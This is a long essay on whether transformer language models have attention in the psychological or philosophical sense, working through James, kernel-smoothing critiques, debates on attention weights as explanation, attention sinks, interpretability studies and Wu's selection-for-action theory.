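# Do Language Models Have Agentive Attention, and Does It Matter for Alignment?

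## What attention is in people and in transformers

In psychology and philosophy, attention is mental selection, as when someone at a party listens to one voice and tunes out the rest. In machine learning, attention is a step in a calculation. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use it to mix information from earlier parts of a text into the part they are processing. It is not obvious how much the two kinds of attention have in common. Philosophers care because many of them treat attention as something an agent does. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend, care because a system that attends to the right things may seem likely to do the right things. The dispute is about *agentive attention*, meaning attention that an agent directs or that guides what the agent does, as opposed to any weighting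 of information. The questions are whether language models have it and whether it would help with alignment if they did.

### Attention in people

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist and philosopher William James defined attention as "the taking possession by the mind, in clear and vivid form", of a single object or train of thought when several seem possible at the same time. He added that it involves "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". His definition therefore includes a mind that selects and a purpose for selecting, as well as the fact that one thing gets priority over others. A machine could easily give one thing priority without having a mind or a purpose. Much of the disagreement about language models is about whether the mind and the purpose are essential to attention or only happen to accompany it in people.

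James thought that interest determines what attention selects. Millions of things reach a person's senses but never enter their experience, because they hold no interest for that person. He was arguing against Herbert Spencer, who in James's telling treated the mind as clay shaped by whatever falls on it most often. James answered that dogs bred for generations among the statues of the Vatican would become experts on the smells at the bottom of the pedestals but not judges of sculpture.

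He also divided attention into passive and voluntary kinds. Passive attention goes to whatever is loud, sudden, bright or moving, and to things that appeal to an instinct. Voluntary attention takes effort. His example is a dinner guest who resolutely listens to a neighbour's dull, quiet advice while everyone around them laughs about something more exciting. Psychologists now usually distinguish *stimulus-driven* (or bottom-up) attention, which a striking stimulus captures, from *top-down* attention, which a goal or an instruction directs.

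The line between them is not sharp. James noted that a person will hardly miss a faint tap on the window-pane if they know it as a lover's signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes research on a further influence that is neither a present goal nor a striking stimulus, which is a person's history of dealing with similar things. Voluntary control is also less direct than it sounds. James held that nobody keeps up voluntary attention for more than a few seconds at a time, and that sustained concentration is a series of efforts to bring the topic back. He cited the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who looked at a different pattern of lines with each eye. Helmholtz could not keep one pattern in view just by resolving to, but he could by setting himself to count its lines. People steer their attention largely by giving themselves something to find out, so if an instruction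 affects attention only indirectly, that is not evidence that a person or a machine lacks control.

*Salience* is the power of a thing to draw attention. A line of research going back to Koch and Ullman in 1985 posits a "salience map" in the brain, a representation of the places in a scene in which the properties of the object at each place determine how likely that place is to receive attention. Some later versions add emotional value and relevance to the current task to properties such as brightness and movement, which makes salience a relation between a thing and a particular perceiver. Salience alone does not determine what receives attention. In the biased-competition model of Robert Desimone and John Duncan, stimuli compete for the responses of neurons at many stages of vision, and a top-down signal biases this competition without fully determining the outcome.

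Attention also varies in how widely it spreads. *Focused* attention concentrates on one thing, and *distributed* attention covers many at once. James described a scale with full concentration at one end and a scattered, vacant stare at the other. How many things a person can take in depends on how they group them. William Hamilton, whom James quotes, thought a person can take in about six or seven marbles at a glance, but can take in as many groups if they see the marbles in threes or fives. Separate tasks are harder to combine, but it can be done. The French psychologist Paulhan wrote out four verses of one poem while reciting eleven of another in 40 seconds, compared with 53 seconds when he did one after the other. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed a different picture, modelled on the telephone exchange. He argued that the senses deliver more than the brain can fully process, so there must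 be a bottleneck, and whatever gets through it has received attention. That picture dominated for decades. Ulric Neisser's experiments in the 1970s provided evidence against its simplest form, because people with the right training could do two demanding tasks together with little interference.

Attending to something is different from being conscious of it, though the two are hard to separate in practice. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a video of a basketball-type game, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the middle of it. Some theorists conclude that there is no consciousness without attention. But the viewers may have seen the gorilla and immediately forgotten it, or had an experience too shapeless to report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviour alone may not be able to distinguish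 between these explanations. There is also good evidence that people process the meaning of some words and objects that they neither attend to nor know they have seen. We can therefore ask whether language models attend without first settling whether they are conscious, and most of the evidence bears only on whether they attend.

### How a transformer computes attention

The name "attention" came from machine translation. Many translation networks used to pack a whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead gave the part of the network that writes the translation a separate vector for each source word and a learned way of weighting these vectors. The paper describes this part, intuitively, as deciding which bits of the sentence "to pay attention to".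 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the first transformer, in which attention replaced the older machinery for reading a sentence one word at a time. In *Transformers*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, Millière (2025) calls the label "attention" potentially misleading because the design did not come directly out of research on the mind.

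A transformer works on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model and far longer in large recent ones. At first, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity and position in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the vector for "it" is of little use until the model connects "it" with "class".

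Attention makes the connection. At every position, the network multiplies the vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training, and so gets three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query at "it" serves for comparison with the keys at the positions it can draw on. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This gives a single number, a score, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The value holds the information that a position will pass on in proportion to how well its key matched. For all positions at once, the calculation is

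Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, QKᵀ is the table of all the scores, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into *attention weights*. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one.

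In a simplified example, "it" draws on only three positions, "class", "student" and "because", whose scores after the division by √d are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then adds up the three value vectors in those proportions. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the position for "it" receives roughly (0.76, 0.33).

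The division by √d controls how sharply the weights concentrate. In the original model d is 64, so √d is 8, and the raw dot products behind the example would be 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, the softmax would give "class" more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with tiny gradients, which training uses to adjust the network.

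Every weight in this scheme is above zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. The exception is that when a transformer generates text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on what comes after it. James's "withdrawal" sounds more absolute, but people may also take in some of what they don't attend to. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024), a comparison of attention in people and in transformers, cites Anne Treisman's 1964 proposal that the mind weakens unattended information without blocking it. The weights in a transformer must also add up to one, so the calculation can't give little weight to everything. If all three scores were equal, each position would get a third, however poor the matches were.

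One such calculation, with its own learned tables for queries, keys and values, is an *attention head*. The original transformer ran eight heads side by side in each layer, and the half that wrote the translation had six layers. That makes 48 heads for attending to the text so far, each with its own weights at every position. It had additional heads for looking back at the source sentence, but most current language models don't have these. Heads can specialise, and Millière and Buckner mention subject-verb agreement and the link between a pronoun and what it refers to as examples. A transformer therefore has no single distribution of attention. Anyone who reports that a model "attended to" a word has picked a head and a layer, or has averaged over many of them, and the choice can change the result.

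The *residual stream* connects the heads. It is a running vector at each position, which starts as the token's own vector and which every layer reads and updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each head reads from the stream and adds its result back in, where it stays for later layers unless one of them cancels it. Every layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the heads move information from one position to another.

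Within a head, the queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values and a final output table separately determine what the head carries across. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on small models with the feed-forward parts removed, but the algebra of a single head is the same in a large model. So in the example, we can't tell from the weight of 0.67 on "class" what information about "class" the head passed on, or whether any later layer used it.

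Transformer attention does not resemble Broadbent's bottleneck. A transformer can process every part of its input in parallel, given enough computing power, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that its attention extracts relations within the data rather than solving a problem of limited capacity. That seems right for the attention heads alone, but capacity is scarce elsewhere in the network. All the layers share one residual stream, and each feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues expect the stream's capacity to be in very high demand. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information that earlier layers had written. If a transformer has to ration capacity anywhere, it is more likely to do so in the residual stream than in the softmax.

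To produce text, the network turns the residual stream at the last position after the final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. It repeats this process for each new token, and later positions can attend to the tokens already added.

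The word "weights" refers to two different sets of numbers in a transformer. Training sets the network's own weights, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and these don't change in ordinary use. The network computes attention weights afresh for each text. Zhao and colleagues stress that the network's own weights are fixed when they call attention in transformers entirely data-driven, in contrast to the interplay of top-down and stimulus-driven control in people. The contrast is complicated by the way attention weights depend on the text. An instruction such as "look only at the dates" is part of the text, so it can alter the queries and keys at every later position, and through them the attention weights. We can't tell from the attention formula whether this is top-down control or the effect of one more stimulus, because the formula treats all tokens alike.

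In the AI industry, a language model is now commonly called an *agent* when it runs in a loop with a program that lets it use tools, such as a web search or a file reader. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another request, and the loop runs until the task is finished or the program stops it.

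### Four things "what the model attends to" can mean

Suppose a user asks such an agent when a lease ends. The lease gives the date in an ordinary sentence on page nine and has a clause about pets in capital letters on page one. What does the agent attend to?

One answer is to cite the attention weights. For example, a head at one position might put a weight of 0.67 on a particular token. A researcher with access to the model can read these weights exactly, which is a large part of their appeal. They show where a head drew information from, but they are a poor guide to how much difference that information made, because a head can put most of its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero and so move almost no information.

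*Learned salience* is a trained model's tendency to let some kinds of information shape its output more than others, wherever in the network this happens. If the agent gives the wrong end date when the pet clause is in capitals, but the right one when the clause is in lower case, then the capitals were salient to the model in this sense. The feed-forward networks may contribute as much to this effect as the attention heads. Researchers can test for learned salience by changing the input and comparing the outputs, without looking at attention weights. It is the nearest thing in a model to the pull of James's tap on the window, or of the pedestals on his dogs, because past training gives certain inputs a power that they lack in themselves. The comparison is only about influence and does not imply that anything in the model takes an interest.

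A third meaning of attention is what the model has in mind, so to speak, while it works. Some theories of the brain posit a *workspace*, a small set of internal representations that are available for report, control and flexible reasoning, while most processing goes on outside it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Claude, Anthropic's language model, contains something that plays much of this role, which they call the J-space. The concept of a deadline might be active in the workspace while the model reads the lease, even if the lease never uses the word. Conversely, the capital letters might skew the answer even if nothing about capitals or pets is ever in the workspace for the model to report.

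The last meaning of attention is the one people use about each other. An agent might open one file rather than another, search for "termination", quote page nine, and send the user a date. The record of its tool calls shows all of this, without any need to look inside the network. This meaning is also the closest to James's description of dealing effectively with some things at the expense of others, and it may be the only one that matters to a user who wants the right date. But the record also has gaps, because an agent can open the lease, quote the correct clause, and still take its answer from an old email earlier in the text.

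## The view that transformer attention is attention in name only

On the deflationary view, transformer attention is an old statistical method that should never have been given a name from psychology. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues for this in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). He had read Vaswani and colleagues' paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but he didn't understand what "attention" was supposed to be doing until he recognised it as kernel smoothing, a method from 1964.

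### Attention as kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing is a way to guess the value of a function at a new point from known examples. Suppose we have rainfall readings from several weather stations and want to estimate the rainfall at a farm that has none. We could copy the reading of the nearest station. We could also average all the readings and give more weight to the stations that are closer, which is what E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed. If x₁ to xₙ are the known points, y₁ to yₙ are the values there, and x₀ is the new point, then

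estimate at x₀ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

K is the *kernel*, a non-negative function that measures how similar two points are. Dividing by the sum of all the kernel values makes the weights add up to one.

With the kernel K(xᵢ, x₀) = exp(W₁xᵢ · W₂x₀ / √d), where W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of numbers, the smoother becomes the attention formula for one head. W₂x₀ is the query, each W₁xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ is a value, and the exponential and the division together are the softmax. In the earlier example of "it", the kernel values are the exponentials of the three scores. A layer with many heads runs many smoothers with different kernels and combines their results. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with the first published statement of the equivalence, in 2019. The equivalence follows from algebra, so the disagreement is about what it implies.

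Shalizi therefore thinks the name is "at best a joke", and he gives two reasons. Human attention is selective, but kernel smoothing gives some weight to every available vector. What a person attends to also depends on their current state, whereas the weights here depend only on the similarity between the new point and the available ones. He expects both contrasts to hold for other animals too. He warns that these are working notes that probably contain errors. He also acknowledges that capable people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like what language models can do.

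Shalizi also accuses the field of "wishful mnemonics", a term from McDermott's (1976) *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Programmers use a wishful mnemonic when they name part of a program after a mental ability they hope it has, such as calling its main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Melanie Mitchell revived the charge in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", and Montemayor's (2023) *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* includes "attention" among the words that AI researchers have borrowed without justification. Montemayor defines attention as a kind of mental agency and holds that having it is enough to make a system an agent capable of knowledge. If he is right, anyone who takes the engineers' label literally is committed to saying that every transformer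 is an agent.

Critics are right that the name "attention" is not evidence that transformers attend to anything, but this doesn't show that they don't. If engineers had called the mechanism kernel smoothing from the start, we would still have to find out whether the models built with it have attention.

### Whether attention weights explain a model's output

If "attention" were an apt name, we might expect the largest weights to fall on whatever matters most to the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They mainly used an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and has a single attention layer on top.

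They first compared the attention weights with other measures of how important each word was, such as how much the output changed when they left the word out. The weights often did not correlate with these measures. Then they kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights can't be the explanation for it.

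Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first result convincing and objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any network would learn to produce such weights. The task also made alternative weights easy to find, because the network had to reduce each film review, 179 tokens on average, to a single number, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same average. Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one.

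They also ran their own tests, first forcing all the attention weights to be equal. A network that sorted news stories into world and business news then had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned weights. Learning the weights barely helped on that task, so it could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. For the remaining tasks, they trained an "adversary", a complete network that learned to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested they could.

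In the most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed a fixed set of attention weights on a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation, to see whether the weights were useful outside the network that had produced them. The four tasks were to diagnose diabetes and to tell acute from chronic anaemia, both from hospital records, and to judge the sentiment of sentences and of film reviews.

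| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights did better than those the simple network learned itself on all four tasks. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sentiment tasks. Trained attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter, which is evidence against the idea that they are arbitrary. But the adversary had still reached the same predictions with different weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that this is a reason for caution for anyone seeking the one true explanation of a model's decision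 in its attention.

The debate was not settled. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the later work and found that the answer depended on the task and on what people meant by an explanation. Serrano and Smith had shown that removing the words with the most attention changed a model's decision less often than removing the words ranked highest by a gradient-based measure. Brunner and colleagues had proved that attention weights in transformers split into two parts, only one of which affects the output. But Clark and colleagues had found attention heads that reliably linked verbs to their objects and nouns to their determiners, so the weights seemed to be a better guide to how a model handles syntax than to its decisions.

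Much of this work was on small classifiers, so it may not apply to models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a direct test on four such models. They added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, because other experiments had suggested that these tokens help a model retain context. In the two models for which they give figures, attention to these tokens rose by 16% and 24%. Two models did no better or worse, one showed signs of harm, and the results for the last roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what the network has computed at their positions rather than through how much attention they get.

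This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The largest of the models had about 3 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results were at distances of 40 to 90. They also pushed every head in every layer in the same direction, which is a crude intervention if different heads have different jobs. The experiment does count against using average attention as a measure of importance, as some memory-saving methods do when they keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard the rest.

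### Attention sinks

The most striking mismatch between weight and importance is the *attention sink*, in which many heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which credits the discovery to Xiao and colleagues, gives the share as 20–50% in some cases, even when the token only marks the start of the text. If the weights measured attention, the model would sometimes be giving up to half its attention to something with no content.

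The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because it is always there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that its position is also unusual, because every later token can draw on it but the mask prevents it from drawing on any of them.

Some invented numbers show what a head gains from this. If we add a start marker with a score of 4 and a value vector of (0.01, 0.01) to the example of "it", the exponential of its score is 54.6, so it takes 83% of the weight and "class" drops from 67% to 11%. The marker contributes 0.83 × (0.01, 0.01), or about (0.008, 0.008), to the result. "Class" contributes 0.11 × (1, 0), or (0.11, 0), which is nearly ten times as much despite its smaller weight. The head's total output falls from (0.76, 0.33) to roughly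 (0.14, 0.06). The marker adds almost nothing of its own but cuts the output to less than a fifth. Real sinks seem to follow this pattern. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink token consistently has the smallest norm (the shortest vector), both in ordinary language models and in diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes.

Turning heads down in this way may be useful. Each attention layer mixes information from different positions, and after dozens of layers the positions could become hard to tell apart. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments that sinks protect a model against this over-mixing.

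*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how sinks form in the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, write enormous values into a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. The values stay there until blocks near the end cancel them with equally large values of the opposite sign. Each block in between rescales its input to a standard length, and a vector with a few enormous entries comes out almost the same whatever the text is about. This gives the heads a fixed target for their spare weight. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the enormous values or the sinks without making the models worse at predicting text, so they think the two occur together because of an accident of current designs.

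Other designs do without sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with an extra gate that can shrink a head's output nearly to zero, depending on the query. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, these models had no sink and performed better than models without the gate. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax so that all of a head's weights can approach zero together. But a model trained with a sink may need it, and removing the start marker from such a model can do a lot of damage. Researchers haven't settled whether sinks are worth having. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) proposes training methods that help models form them, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

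Sinks are good evidence that a weight does not measure importance. They support Shalizi's first contrast, that the mechanism excludes nothing, less well, because a head with a sink or a gate can in effect take in nothing. The softmax can also come very close to excluding a single token. A token whose score is 20 below the best one gets a weight of at most about two billionths, which has almost the same effect as zero.

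### What the scores depend on

Shalizi's more serious contrast is that the weights depend on similarity and not on the state of the organism. One reply is that "similarity" understates what a head can respond to. The query at "it" comes from the residual stream, where earlier layers have added information about the rest of the sentence, the topic and any instructions. The same word can therefore produce different queries in different contexts, so the head can attend to different things.

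The word "similarity" is also imprecise. In ordinary kernel smoothing, the kernel is largest when the two points are identical. A transformer computes queries and keys with separate weight matrices, so identical tokens need not match best, and a pronoun can match a noun that it does not resemble.

*Induction heads*, the best-known example of heads with an identifiable job, continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. At the word "Sally", one head has attended to the previous token and recorded in the residual stream that it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head's query matches that record. The head attends to "Sally" and copies the name to the current position, and the model predicts "Sally" as the next word. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a 2022 paper that explored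 whether induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its input text.

It is one thing to know that a head attends to "Sally" and another to know why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They first trained an additional network to rewrite each vector in the residual stream as a sum of *features*, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. If the vector at the query position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then multiplying out the dot product gives

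score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

plus some terms for whatever the features miss. W is the product of the head's query and key tables. Each pair of features thus makes its own contribution to the score, and researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. Using the product also avoids a problem that Shalizi points out: if we rotate the queries and keys together, every number in them changes but the scores stay the same, so the separate tables are hard to interpret.

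In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough once they froze the attention of all the others, so they suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. Such compensation may be one reason changing a large model's attention can leave its output the same.

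The researchers also prompted the model in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The model answered "grand", and the heads responsible relied partly on a query-side feature for opposites. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model offered synonyms of "petit" instead. The request changed what these heads did with "petit", which is more than we would expect from a fixed comparison between words.

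The hardest case for "just similarity" to explain came from asking a model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two fitted, and another did so when they clashed. In the second group, W tended to turn a match into a negative score. Kamath and colleagues flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" by swapping the yellow feature for the red one in the queries of both groups. The same heads seemed to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23. A head that attends to things because they don't fit is still algebraically a kernel smoother, but "similarity" is a poor description of what drives its attention.

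Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, reached a compatible result using a different method. They found that high attention scores arise when features of the query and the key align within a few small, interpretable subspaces.

The evidence from Claude is limited to a handful of short prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only these roles in other contexts. Their method explains a position's attention score better than it explains why that position scored higher than others. Still, the interventions show that where a head attends can determine a model's output, for reasons that researchers can partly identify.

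A deflationist can accept all of this and point out that the "state" in the residual stream is itself computed from the text. Shalizi notes that a language model's predictions depend only on the tokens within a window of limited length. Unlike a hungry animal, which brings its hunger to whatever it meets, a model brings only its trained weights and the text it has been given. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that the transformer architecture has no inherent cognitive states. I think this is the best version of the second contrast, but it is now about what the whole system carries from one situation to the next rather than about kernel smoothing. The kernel formula can't settle that, because it applies to whatever vectors the rest of the network supplies.

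We should likewise distinguish a single head from the model as a whole. In the biased-competition account of human vision, no single neuron attends to anything, but nobody concludes from this that people don't attend. Shalizi's argument establishes that computing a weighted average isn't enough for a head to attend in the psychologist's sense, and the work on weights and sinks adds that we can't tell from those averages what matters to a model. These points leave open whether a network of many such heads selects some information and acts on it, which is all that attending requires on some theories of attention.

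## The view that attention is selection for action

Wayne Wu, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended a theory of this kind since 2011. He holds that to attend to something is to select it in order to guide a response. If he is right, we could find out whether a language model attends by looking at what it selects and what it does as a result, without knowing whether it works like a brain.

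Suppose an assistant has to use the messages in a woman's inbox to book her travel for next week. One is an invitation to a conference in Lisbon, with the dates. In another, her brother writes that their father has had a stroke and is in hospital in Leeds. The rest are newsletters and receipts. The assistant could be a person or a language model, but it is easier to begin with a person.

### The Selection Problem

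Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011) starts from a simpler case. Someone sees a football and a basketball and could kick either ball with either leg, but can make only one of these four kicks at a time. No kick happens unless something settles which ball guides which leg. Wu first called this the Many-Many Problem, because there are many inputs and many possible responses, but now usually calls it the *Selection Problem*. The assistant faces one too, since they could respond to the invitation or to the brother's message, and in either case could book a flight or phone the woman.

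Real situations have far more inputs and responses than this. A kicker needs the location of the ball but not its colour, and the assistant needs the dates in the invitation but not the conference logo. Thinking also requires selection. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to bring to mind a fact about Germany rather than one about France.

Wu calls whatever settles a Selection Problem a *bias*. *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, a summary of his 2023 book, defines a bias as something internal that favours one possible action over the others and explains why that action happened. An intention is one kind of bias, and the pull of a striking stimulus is another. The assistant's intention to book travel favours the invitation, while the word "stroke" favours the brother's message. Wu distinguishes a bias from a target of attention. A person who knows a rule of logic doesn't have to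 consult it as a further premise, because knowing the rule can direct their focus to the right parts of the premises they already have. Similarly, the assistant can look for dates and cities because of the instruction without thinking about the instruction.

If the assistant takes the dates from the invitation and books a flight to match, the assistant has selected the invitation to guide a response, and attending to the invitation requires nothing more than this selection. Wu writes in *Movements of Mind. Post 2* that attention "comes for free" once an agent solves the Selection Problem.

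People move their eyes one to three times a second, mostly without noticing. Wu counts these unnoticed movements as *automatic* attention. He thinks the same action can be controlled in some respects and automatic in others. In his example from *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, a person reaching for a glass intends the reach but not the exact rotation of the wrist. "Action" here includes mental acts such as remembering and, according to *What is Attention?*, simple behaviours that nobody intends, such as turning towards a loud bang.

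### What the experiments presuppose

Wu has defended a stronger and a weaker version of the theory. The stronger version says that S attends to X if and only if S selects X for action, so neither can occur without the other. The weaker version keeps only one direction of this biconditional. Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* (2024) states it as "If S selects X to guide response, then S attends to X".

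The difference matters if the assistant reads the brother's message, is briefly shaken by it, and then carries on booking. Most people would say that the message had the assistant's attention. To agree, a defender of the biconditional has to find some response that the message guided, such as storing it in memory. The weaker claim avoids this difficulty because it allows attention without any response. But for the same reason, we can use it only to show that a person or a model attends to something, not that they don't. A critic who wants to deny that language models attend therefore needs the biconditional or another theory.

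Wu's main argument for the weaker claim is that psychologists already rely on it. In *dichotic listening*, people hear a different stream of speech in each ear and repeat one stream aloud. Psychologists conclude that they are attending to the words they repeat. In *spatial cueing*, a cue such as an arrow indicates where a target will probably appear. People respond better when the arrow is right and worse when it is wrong, compared with an uninformative cue. In both cases, the experimenter directs attention by giving people a task they can only do by selecting a particular thing.

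In experiments on the *attentional blink*, people watch about ten items a second flash up in one place, for instance digits with two letters among them, and then have to report the letters. If the second letter comes roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, they often miss it. Psychologists say that attention has "blinked". Wu thinks this description only makes sense if selecting the first letter in order to report it was a case of attention, and selecting the second would have been too.

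Researchers have used versions of spatial cueing on mice, birds and bees. Bees have no neocortex, where scientists have mostly looked for the basis of attention in primates. According to Wu, we credit bees with attention because they can respond selectively to a location. If this is a good enough reason, the lack of a brain can't by itself disqualify a language model from having attention.

### Buehler's objection

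In *Seeing Circles*, Denis Buehler (2022) denies that psychologists are committed to Wu's claim. He points out that an experimenter only needs tasks that clearly involve attention. It doesn't follow that every case of selecting something for a task involves attention.

Buehler's main example is an attentional blink experiment by Joo and colleagues. People saw a digit, then two groups of circles, and had to say which group had the larger average size. When they also had to identify the digit, the timing should have made them miss the circles. But they were right 69.0% of the time in that condition, and 68.9% of the time when they could ignore the digit. Joo and colleagues concluded that the information was available "even in the absence of focused attention". Buehler infers that people can select average size for a task without attending to it.

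To support this, he cites recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. One component, the N2pc, is widely regarded as a sign that someone has selected a stimulus by attending to it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the N2pc disappeared during a demanding version of the blink. Buehler thinks such neural signs may eventually replace behaviour as the test of attention. He acknowledges that, to his knowledge, nobody had recorded the N2pc during the circle task. He also says his main point would survive if people did attend to the circles, because researchers plainly treat selection without attention as a possibility to investigate.

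Wu replies that Buehler has overlooked the word "focused". Joo and colleagues wrote that people judge average size best when their attention is distributed, so the experiment may show only that the blink affects focused attention but not distributed attention. The N2pc is also the wrong kind of evidence. Researchers calculate it from the difference between electrodes on the left and right of the head, so it can't appear when all the stimuli are in the centre of the screen, as they are in the standard blink experiment. If a missing N2pc meant that attention was missing, people in that experiment would not be attending even to the first letter, which they report correctly.

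Wu's reply about the N2pc seems decisive. His reply about the circles shows that his claim is compatible with the experiment, but not that psychologists must accept it. Buehler is right that psychologists carefully designed these tasks for creatures they already believed could attend. He objects to generalising from them even to ordinary human actions such as kicking a ball, and generalising to a language model is a much bigger step.

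Other critics have offered everyday counterexamples, such as Sebastian Watzl's case of someone who comes home and turns on the light without thinking about the switch. Wu answers that the person may still be attending automatically, and that introspection is a poor guide to whether automatic attention is present. The defence is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people's reports that they were not attending become only weak evidence against it.

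### Limited capacity and cognitive unison

Theories that tie attention to limited capacity, such as Broadbent's, differ on where the bottleneck is. Broadbent placed it early, so on his theory the brain processes only simple features, such as the pitch of a voice, without attention. "Late selection" theorists thought that the brain also works out the meaning of what people ignore, and that attention determines what reaches awareness and memory. Nilli Lavie's load theory combines the two ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that people process distractions less when their task makes heavy demands on perception.

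Wu thinks selection would be necessary even if capacity were unlimited, though he doesn't deny that it is limited. A person with unlimited mental capacity still couldn't kick both balls with both legs at once. In his 2024 encyclopedia article *Attention*, Wu also distinguishes the claim that attention is a limited resource from the claim that it uses one, as a car uses petrol without being petrol. A transformer that processes a whole inbox in parallel may have little need for attention on a strict bottleneck theory, but on Wu's theory it needs attention whenever it has to do one thing rather than another.

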